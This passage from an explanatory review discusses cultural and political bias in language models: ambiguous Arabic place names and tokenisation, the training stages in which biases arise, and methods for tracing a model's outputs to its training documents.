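Accuracy was highest for names that occurred between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. It was often low for names that occurred fewer than ten times, which sparse data could explain. It was also often low for names that occurred more than a million times, and this drop was much larger in Arabic than in English.

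Many of these very common names are also ordinary Arabic words. The word for the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped". A model that found makloube in an English text missed it in the Arabic version, although it found lasagne in both. One Arab place has a name that also means "proposed". English has such words too, but capital letters usually distinguish the name Mark from a mark on the wall, and Arabic has no capitals. A count of a million is misleading in these cases, because most of the occurrences probably have nothing to do with the place or the dish, and the model may have been trained on very little text about either.

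To check this explanation, Naous and Xu looked up the 100 most common place names in each Arab country in a dictionary. Most of the models reached about 90% accuracy on names with no other meaning. On names that were also ordinary words, even the models with around 70 billion weights barely reached 70%. Llama 3.3 did best on countries such as the Comoros, where place names come from Comorian and mean nothing else in Arabic. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% in countries where many place names are also ordinary words.

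Western place names rarely have this problem in Arabic because they are transliterations, which seldom match an Arabic word. There are exceptions, such as "Ben", which looks the same as the Arabic for "son of". Part of the apparent preference for the West therefore comes from an advantage that foreign names have in Arabic text. This doesn't help an Arab user whose town the model fails to recognise, but the cause is different from the one most people would assume.

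Languages that share the Arabic script add to the confusion. For instance, the name of the Moroccan town Ouezzane is also the Farsi word for "weight". The more often the name of an Arab place or dish appeared in text in Farsi, Urdu and related languages, the worse the models did on it. The effect was weaker for personal names, perhaps because speakers of those languages use many of the same ones.

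### What the tokeniser contributes

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokeniser's vocabulary by merging letter sequences that often occur together, so very common words tend to become single tokens, while rare ones remain in several pieces. Each token enters the model as one fixed list of numbers. If a town's name is a single token and also means "proposed", both meanings start from the same list, and the model can tell them apart only by the surrounding words.

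Naous and Xu found that models did better on place names that the tokeniser split into several tokens than on names it kept as a single token. They did worst on single-token names that also had another meaning. On single-token names, models with a medium-sized Arabic vocabulary did better than models with a very large one. The problem was most visible in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic text and has a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens.

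This part of the argument is plausible but less secure than the part about word meanings. Common words are more likely to be ambiguous and more likely to become single tokens, so it is hard to say how much harm comes from the tokenisation itself. The models differed in size, design and training text as well as vocabulary. Training one model twice on the same text, with a different tokeniser each time, would give a much clearer answer.

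The Arabic result does not hold for all non-Western languages. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine Asian languages and found that accuracy gaps between local and Western entities were again mostly larger in the local language than in English, but often favoured the local entities. In Japanese, all four models did better on Japanese entities than on Western ones, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. In Vietnamese, two of the models did about 14 points worse on Vietnamese entities.

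A larger vocabulary does not always do harm. Naous and colleagues compared Llama with the Chinese model Qwen and found that the model with more tokens for a language's script usually chose culturally appropriate words more often. This is consistent with the Arabic finding if a language needs a reasonable number of tokens and only an excess causes trouble. But a larger share of the vocabulary also suggests that the developer had more text in that script, and the extra text may explain the better word choices.

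Another experiment suggests that the number of tokens in a name matters less than whether the model has learned the spelling. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) studied names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, which tokenisers split into about three times as many tokens as names in Latin letters. Converting the names automatically into Latin letters cut their average length in Qwen from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but did not reliably improve the model's ability to match them. Using the customary Latin spelling instead brought performance almost exactly to the level for names originally written in Latin letters.

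### When more data is the wrong remedy

Developers and critics tend to attribute cultural bias to unbalanced training data and propose adding more data from the neglected culture. They are probably right about a dish that appears only eight times in the training data. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of cultural knowledge, reports a small French comparison consistent with the idea that text written by local people improves a model's knowledge of their culture, although the models also differed in other ways. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review of the field, treats coverage in the training data as one of the strongest predictors of performance, but concludes that more data is not enough.

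More Arabic text may well not help with the town whose name means "proposed". It would bring more uses of the ordinary word along with the few that refer to the town, and if the developer also enlarged the Arabic vocabulary, more ambiguous names would become single tokens. Text in which the name clearly refers to a place would be more useful. A better tokeniser might be too, but Naous and Xu, who call for one, have not tested it.

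The error of putting Koreans in kimonos might need yet another remedy. If the association comes from articles that treat East Asian dress as a single subject, adding more such articles could strengthen it, even if each one mentions the hanbok. Adding articles about Korea alone would be safer. This is a guess, but a developer could test it on a small model before spending money on a large one.

Whether a developer could have prevented a bias also depends on its cause. A developer can say, with some justification, that it did not write the web and cannot control how rarely people there mention Yemen. It cannot say the same of the tokeniser, which its own engineers choose before pretraining and can change later. AceGPT's developers, for example, added Arabic tokens to an existing model, Llama 2, and then trained it further on Arabic text.

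## Which stage of training introduces a bias?

Developers do not write the web text they use in pretraining, and filtering it has limited effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, and found that 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Only 12% of these documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked all such sites would still have collected most of the material.

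In post-training, by contrast, the developer chooses or pays for the example answers and decides what to reward, so a bias that first appears there is harder to excuse, even if nobody intended it. But studies that tried to find which stage introduces a bias have reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

### Political leanings in the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of the open models Falcon 2, Pythia and the smaller Olmo 3. They randomly sampled English documents, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

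| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, shorter follow-up stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, pairs of answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contain less political content, but that content is more one-sided. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning material may be higher, because in a test on news articles the labelling missed 41% of left-leaning articles and 25% of right-leaning ones.

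Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For the text, they calculated:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 60 documents in the training text support a policy and 20 oppose it, the text's stance is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. The models' stances come from 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with each statement worded in many ways. The correlation between the text's stances and the model's averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining text, and 0.96 between the version trained on example answers and those answers. For Pythia it was 0.66, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true value could be zero.

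These correlations rest on only eight issues and cannot show which stage introduced a bias. The four pretraining collections lean the same way on every issue, and their stances correlate at 0.96 with one another, so Falcon's opinions would probably match Pythia's training text almost as well as Falcon's own. The post-training data lean the same way too. Olmo 3 provides more useful evidence because its base model, before post-training, already leaned in the same directions as the finished model, though less strongly. Post-training therefore cannot be the only source of its opinions.

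### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about national preferences. They compared seven open base models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, with the chat models the same companies made from them. The models read short accounts of a conflict between two countries and had to choose which country acted more justifiably. In one account, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the pilot was lost.

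The researchers varied the order of the countries and which one was the aggressor. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, because a model that really favours China should then change its answer. They kept the 31 scenarios, out of 79, in which answers reliably reversed. For each comparison they calculated:

preference for China = log [p(answer naming China) / p(answer naming the other country)]

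Zero is neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 averaged −0.15 as a base model and +2.91 as a chat model. Undoing the logarithm turns these figures into odds:

base model: e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86 to 1
chat model: e^(2.91) ≈ 18 to 1
change: e^(3.06) ≈ 21 times

The base model was almost evenly divided, but the chat model strongly favoured China. Qwen's chat model also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", and disfavoured one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland", so it cannot simply have been repeating what it had read about China.

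The evidence for the other companies is weaker. In six of the seven pairs, the shift matched the maker's origin, with Chinese models moving towards China and Western ones away from it. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125), which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A test that also used the size of the shifts gave p = 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side.

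One of the six matching pairs is also doubtful. The base version of GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored −1.47, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its training already included instruction data. They left the model out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral but kept it in the count of shifts. Without it, five of six pairs would match, with p ≈ 0.22.

The size of Qwen's preference depends on the prompt. When the model explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, its score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, and it chose China about as often as the other country.

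A neutral score for a base model is also ambiguous, because the model may have no preference or the question may fail to bring one out. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers only 0.04% of its probability, so its score is weak evidence of what it prefers. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences their test did not detect, so the title of their paper is too strong.

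### Swapping the instruction data

Comparing a model before and after post-training shows when a bias becomes visible, but not whether a different base model would have acquired the same bias from the same post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this by swapping the instruction data of two models.

The study covered 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". A few, such as stereotyping, overlap with cultural bias, but most have little to do with it. The base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The instruction datasets were Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks, and Tulu-2, a curated set of dialogues.

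| Base model | Trained on Flan | Trained on Tulu-2 |
|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | original pairing | swapped |
| OLMo-7B | swapped | original pairing |

The researchers trained each combination three times with different random settings to see how much the results varied by chance. Models in the same column should resemble each other if the instruction data determine the biases, while models in the same row should resemble each other if the base model does.

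The distance between two models' lists of 32 scores shows how much the models differ. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. Grouping by instruction data made less difference (1.24 within a group and 1.28 between groups). On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. The base model mattered more, but both scores are low, so neither grouping separated the models well. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on Tulu-2 and another dataset showed the same pattern.

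The experiment changed the instruction data while keeping the base model fixed, so it provides stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would. But T5 and OLMo differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the result cannot be attributed to the text alone. To save computation, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Both datasets were also general-purpose, so swapping them provides little evidence about what post-training can do when its data contain a clear position on the trait being studied.

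### Latent and expressed bias

Itzhak and colleagues distinguish *latent bias*, a tendency that a model acquires in pretraining, from *observed* or expressed bias, which appears in its answers. This distinction could reconcile their result with Bladon and Bent's, as one of Itzhak and colleagues' own tests shows. The test measured how far the believability of a conclusion affects a model's judgement of a logically valid argument. Both base models scored close to zero (−0.03 for T5 and 0.04 for OLMo). After the original post-training, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32.

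When the researchers swapped the post-training data, most T5 models still had positive scores and most OLMo models still had negative ones. Comparing each model only before and after post-training would have missed this, and both changes would have been attributed to post-training. Post-training made the bias visible, but the base model largely determined its direction. The same could be true of Qwen, since nobody has tested whether Alibaba's post-training would make Llama favour China.

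This explanation risks covering too much, because almost any bias that appears late in training could be called latent. It becomes testable if it predicts that different post-training data will bring out the same bias in the same base model. Itzhak and colleagues found some support for that prediction, but only for cognitive biases.

Other work confirms that base models can look unbiased on tests that finished models fail. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often misleading cues in a prompt changed a model's answer. In four of five model families, the base model changed its answer roughly 0.2% to 4% as often as the finished model did. The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A base model can therefore already contain the effects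 of another model's post-training.

Pretraining also influences the tools used in post-training. Many developers use a reward model, a language model adapted to score answers as human raters would. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer built from different language models but trained on the same human preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built from Meta's Llama gave its highest to "Freedom".

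The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama. When they trained reward models themselves on identical data, the gap narrowed, but removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons between answers. In another developer's pair of reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. A developer that chooses a reward model therefore also chooses some of the values the underlying model picked up in pretraining, probably without knowing it.

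### Changing one stage at a time

Ordinary post-training data can change the political opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. On the contested topics they studied, about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the position in question. After training on WildChat, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

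Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not opinions about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat is so neutral because its answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, a developer that trains on WildChat copies the effects of another company's post-training. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers hardly changed the models' positions, mainly because the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar values.

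Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and varied one group's share of the training examples from 0 to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would typically side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. Having the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration. On questions outside the training data, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites an earlier finding that even small amounts of ideologically biased instruction data can shift a model's positions across topics.

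The type of training also affected how easily Liu and colleagues could undo a preference. A second round of imitating example answers, with equal shares for both groups, restored the balance, but an equally balanced round of training on pairs left much of the preference in place. A developer that responds to a complaint by training on balanced data may therefore fix the problem or leave much of it unsolved, depending on the method.

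Pretraining can create a national preference too, as Waight and colleagues showed with Llama 2. They further pretrained versions of the model on state-scripted Chinese news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or general Chinese web text, then put each version through standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two collections had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

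This is the strongest evidence that national bias does not come only from post-training. However, the size of the effect may differ in commercial models. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, and the new articles came at the end of its pretraining, where they may have had more influence than if they had been mixed in with trillions of other tokens.

### The language of the prompt

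A preference that comes from pretraining text may depend on the language of the question, because a model answering in Chinese probably relies more on its Chinese training text. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then showed nine research assistants the answers in a single language, without saying which prompt had produced each one. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time, as expected by chance.

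Waight and colleagues also found the pattern beyond China, in a study of 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government when asked in the local language than in English. This is consistent with state media influencing the models, but those countries also differ from the others in many other ways, and post-training may vary by language.

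Bladon and Bent's results are more mixed. The French company Mistral's chat model went from −1.46 on France when asked in English (odds of about 4 to 1 against France) to +0.45 in French (1.6 to 1 in favour). The comparison is shaky, because the model assigned only 9% of its probability to the permitted answers in English but 60% in French. Prompts in Chinese moved five of the seven chat models towards China and two away from it, including Qwen, which fell from +2.91 to +1.92.

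All seven base models moved towards China when the prompt was in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81, and the chat models did not move reliably further (p = 0.66). Some of these shifts are tiny, and a language model translated the scenarios, which may have affected the results. But all seven shifts are in the same direction, which suggests that at least some of the effect of language exists before post-training.

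### What would settle it for cultural bias

Findings about political opinions and national loyalties may not apply to everyday cultural associations, such as linking Koreans with kimonos. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday culture. It tested models in 12 languages with questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", without naming a country. In languages other than English, the models' responses included the American answer 50% of the time, though that answer was also correct locally only 26% of the time.

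In every model family tested, this American default was stronger in the post-trained models than in their base models. Another bias, the tendency to favour some countries over others that share their language, such as Spain over Honduras, generally became weaker. Both changes seem to happen because post-trained models list more answers. Asked in Korean for an international phone code, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. The increase in the number of answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in the American default.

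Part of that increase arises because the measure counts any mention of the American answer. A Korean who gets the right code plus an American one is hardly worse off. Omitting the local answer and giving only the American one is worse, and this happened in 6.5% of responses across all the models tested. Still, the study shows that the same post-training can strengthen one cultural bias and weaken another, so even within one model, different biases may come from different stages of training.

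A decisive experiment would change both stages independently. Researchers could train one model design from scratch on two collections of text that are identical except for documents about Korean and Japanese dress. They would then give each base model two versions of post-training, which also differ only in how they treat dress. Suppose the finished models put Korean characters in kimonos this often (the numbers are invented):

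| Pretraining text | Ordinary post-training | Corrected post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 20% |
| Corrected | 10% | 5% |

The effect of each stage is the average difference it makes:

pretraining effect = [(30 − 10) + (20 − 5)] / 2 = 17.5 percentage points
post-training effect = [(30 − 20) + (10 − 5)] / 2 = 7.5 percentage points

The two stages also interact in this example, since corrected post-training removes ten points after ordinary pretraining but only five after corrected pretraining. Researchers would need to repeat each combination with several random settings. They would also need to test the base models with unfinished sentences, as Li and colleagues did with OLMo, because base models handle direct questions badly.

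Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for a cultural bias. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different datasets but called it "costly and unrealistic". It would be affordable with small models, but the results might not hold for large ones. Bladon and Bent suggest testing the intermediate model versions that projects like Olmo release. These tests would show when a bias becomes visible but could miss a latent one.

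A developer can test this more cheaply by applying its post-training to another company's base model. Alibaba, for example, could do this with Qwen's post-training and check whether the resulting model favours China. If it did, Qwen's pretraining could not be the main explanation. Outsiders usually cannot run this test because companies rarely disclose enough about their post-training for others to repeat it.

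## Can an output be traced to particular training documents?

Even when researchers know that a pattern comes from pretraining, trillions of tokens could be responsible for it. Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a particular output. The ideal test, called leave-one-out retraining, is to retrain the model without one document and compare the new model with the original. Many practical methods try to approximate the result of this test without retraining.

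### What removing one document would show

Suppose a model learns from ten invented sentences about wedding dresses. Eight describe a white dress and two a red one, and the model simply reproduces these proportions, so it says "red" with probability 0.2. Retraining it without one sentence gives:

without one red sentence: 1/9 ≈ 0.11
without one white sentence: 2/9 ≈ 0.22

Each red sentence therefore raised the probability by about 0.09, and each white one lowered it by about 0.02. The ideal test works well here.

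Now suppose there are ten million sentences in the same proportion. Without one of the two million red sentences, the probability of "red" is:

1,999,999 / 9,999,999 ≈ 0.19999992

The change is less than one part in ten million. No single sentence matters any more, yet removing all the sentences about red dresses would reduce the probability to zero. This is diffuse causation, in which a whole group of documents determines the pattern, so no one article is the source of what this model learned about red wedding dresses.

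A model can learn some facts from a single document. If only one web page gives the year a village was founded, removing that page from the training data would probably remove the fact from the model. But a link between a nationality and a garment usually appears in a great many texts, and most cultural patterns are probably spread across the training data in a similar way.

Actual retraining could not detect an effect as small as one document's, because two models trained on the same text differ by chance. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared ten versions of the small model Pythia that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On one test, their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

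### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what would happen if a training example had slightly less weight, then extends the estimate to removing the example altogether. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula step by step. For a training document z and an output q, it is:

influence = (1/n) × (gradient of loss on q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of loss on z)

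The loss is the penalty from training, and n is the number of training examples. A gradient lists, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The gradient for z therefore shows which way that document pushed the weights.

H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. It describes the curvature of the loss. The formula uses its inverse to convert a push into a distance, because the same push moves the weights further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply. The gradient for q then converts that movement into a change in the loss on the output (the small ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up). A positive result means that removing the document would make the output less probable.

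The ten wedding sentences need only one weight, the logarithm of the odds of "red". The gradient is −0.8 for a red sentence and 0.2 for a white one, and the curvature is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The output "red" has the same gradient as a red sentence, so:

influence of a red sentence = 1/10 × (−0.8) × (1/0.16) × (−0.8) = 0.40
influence of a white sentence = 1/10 × (−0.8) × (1/0.16) × 0.2 = −0.10

Retraining without the red sentence would raise the loss on "red" by 0.59, and retraining without the white one would lower it by 0.11. The estimate for the white sentence is close. The estimate for the red one is about a third too low, because the formula is meant for small changes and this sentence is half the evidence for "red". With ten million sentences, the estimate is almost exact, but the estimated effect is 0.0000004, which is practically zero.

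A real model's Hessian is too large to store, let alone invert. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so the smaller Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights, would need 49 billion billion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three methods that avoid computing the full Hessian. GradSim ignores curvature and just compares the two gradients. TrackStar estimates curvature from how the gradients of many examples vary together, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. All three first compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers.

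The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would lower the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that the score for a neural network then describes how the model responds when a sentence gets slightly more weight in training, which does not quite predict the effect of retraining without it.

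### Following the training run

Other methods avoid this assumption by looking at the training run instead of only the finished model. The simplest, TracIn, adds up the steps in which the developer used a document:

score = sum over those steps of η × (gradient of loss on q) · (gradient of loss on z)

Here η is again the learning rate. A training step adds to the score if learning from the document at that step also made the output more probable. In practice, researchers calculate the gradients at a few saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. More elaborate methods also estimate how later training strengthened or weakened each document's effect.

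Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked one of the elaborate methods against training reruns that left an example out of a single step. They found that the method's largest avoidable error came from assuming that each weight moves by the learning rate times its gradient. Most developers instead use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight according to its past gradients. Correcting for this raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with about a billion weights.

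Those figures come from runs with low learning rates. With a learning rate 12 times as high, the corrected method reached only 0.28 for the Llama model. The remaining error also grows with the number of training steps that follow the example, because small inaccuracies accumulate.

This is a problem for tracing stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues found that a small OLMo 2 model's preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining. These methods are probably least accurate for the documents that matter most, because almost all of the training came after them. Deng and colleagues did not test pretraining on that scale, but nothing in their results suggests that longer runs would be easier.

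In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train one copy of a finished model towards an output and another away from it, then find the training passages that the two copies predict most differently. They expect learning or unlearning the output to strongly affect the model's predictions of passages that strongly influenced it. In a small test with four generated sentences, removing the passages this method selected and retraining did more damage than removing those selected by three other methods.

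### Looking for resemblance

Some methods measure how closely training documents resemble the output instead of estimating the effect of training. One group runs the output and each training document through the model and compares the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing each text. Another uses a separate embedding model to convert the texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then compares those lists. Both groups take relatively little compute, but they rely on the assumption that documents resembling the output influenced it.

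Text matching is the most literal version of this idea, and it's the only one that already works on a complete modern training collection. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool from the Allen Institute that searches everything used to train its OLMo models. For the largest of them, that is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. When a user asks for a trace, the software takes five steps:

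1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the stretches whose words are jointly the least common, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
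5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared keywords, and colours them by relevance.

The search is fast because the Allen Institute has already sorted the passages that start at each position in the text, much as a dictionary sorts words. It took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

A match proves that the training data contained those words, which is useful if a company denies having used a text, but it doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or as sources that back it up.

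If the model in the wedding example, trained on ten million sentences, wrote "the bride wore a red dress", a trace might show ten documents containing that phrase, picked at random from hundreds of thousands. It would show none of the eight million sentences about white dresses, although they are why the probability of "red" is 0.2 rather than 1. A newspaper that found its own article among the ten could fairly say that the developer had used it, but it would be unreasonable to blame the newspaper for the pattern.

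The absence of a match proves even less, since changing one word can prevent one. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, address this for computer code by first searching for similar snippets and then comparing the closest 100 in detail. They only look for exact copies and copies with renamed variables. They argue that a snippet with a looser resemblance may generalise over many sources, in which case it has no unique source. A sentence about wedding dresses may also generalise over many sources in this way.

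### Do the methods find the right documents?

To test influence functions, researchers need to know which documents a model learned something from. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained small models with and without all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, it presumably learned it from them, and a good method should rank them among the most influential.

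The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the same pattern. For words like "himself", the best influence method reached 30%, while a BM25 keyword search reached 100%. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, no influence method exceeded 35%.

Most of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned only one, and 19% mentioned both. In a separate count, 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", most of which still mentioned a correct name. They probably ranked highly because the method gives extra weight to very short texts. Such errors matter if someone uses the ranking to assign responsibility, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame".

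However, a sentence can help a model learn a pattern without containing it, so an attribution method that selects such a sentence is not always mistaken. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the training text), and retrained the model. This lowered accuracy on every pattern more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

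One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," seems to help a model choose between "themselves" and "itself" in more complicated sentences. Before the researchers set any sentences aside, indirect evidence of this kind made up at least 65% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for each pattern. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern hardly affected the other patterns.

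This is the best evidence that influence scores identify text that matters. It also fits the retraining by Nadkarni and colleagues, in which models still learned facts without the documents that mentioned both terms. If cultural patterns work the same way, some of the texts that lead a model to depict Koreans in kimonos may not mention Korea.

But the check only shows that the 60,000 sentences matter as a group. It does not show that the individual scores are right, and Dai and colleagues say it does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect. The largest drops were mostly for patterns that the models had barely learned.

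Checking the scores by retraining also takes a lot of computing. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models, which took about 5,700 hours on specialised chips, although each model had only 67 million weights. Retraining Olmo 3 just once would take up to 1.2 million chip-hours, about 200 times the total for all 270 models. A company or court examining a commercial model would have to rely on scores that nobody has checked in this way.

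### Choosing the method that suits the claim

Unchecked scores would be less of a worry if the methods agreed with one another. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, internal states, embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and used every method to score 1,000 random training documents.

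Agreement between families was low, and the rankings from gradients and embeddings were practically unrelated. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word matching and embeddings.

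The methods measure different things, so some disagreement is reasonable. A gradient method may pick out examples that teach the same behaviour, while a keyword search picks out examples with the same stock phrases. Two methods could also be equally useful for choosing training data even if their full rankings differ. The study did not test which method was right, and its largest models had 8 billion weights.

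The disagreement between methods is a serious problem for accountability, though. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim, even after other methods have failed to support it. A developer accused of using biased sources could report the ranking that places those sources last. A claimant could do the opposite, and neither would have to falsify anything. Requiring both sides to name their method before seeing the results would help, as would reporting results from one method in each family, but neither remedy would show which ranking is correct.

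### From single documents to groups and concepts

If a pattern comes from a group of documents, the natural solution is to remove the group. Suppose that 1.5 million of the two million red sentences come from texts about Indian weddings, and the rest from texts about Chinese ones. Leave-group-out retraining would then give:

without the Indian texts: 500,000 / 8,500,000 ≈ 0.06
without the Chinese texts: 1,500,000 / 9,500,000 ≈ 0.16

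These effects are large and measurable, and they show that the texts about Indian weddings contribute most. But the two reductions, 0.14 and 0.04, add up to only 0.18, while removing both groups would reduce the probability by the full 0.2. So even in a model this simple, the groups' shares of responsibility don't add up to the total effect.

Influence functions also have trouble with groups of documents, because the standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' individual scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that this treats every example as independent. If a training collection contains two near-copies of an article, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so the sum underestimates the effect of removing both. To correct this, they add a term for every pair of examples, based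 on whether the two push the output in the same direction.

In their tests on small classifiers, the corrected estimates followed the results of actual retraining much more closely than the plain sum did. The correction can still fall well short. Removing half of the two million red sentences would raise the loss on "red" by 0.59, but the plain sum gives 0.40 and the corrected estimate is only 0.42. The correction improves the estimate of how the output responds to a change in the weights, but most of the error here comes from estimating how far the weights move.

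The choice of group also matters. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment on toxic language in which Coalson and colleagues ranked a small model's training documents by influence. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

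The causes of toxic output looked hopelessly diffuse partly because the unit of analysis was the document. Coalson and colleagues looked at tokens instead and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of them. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency. Much of the harmful material had been scattered through otherwise useful documents. Matlin and colleagues add that a successful change to the data does not prove that the explanation behind it was right.

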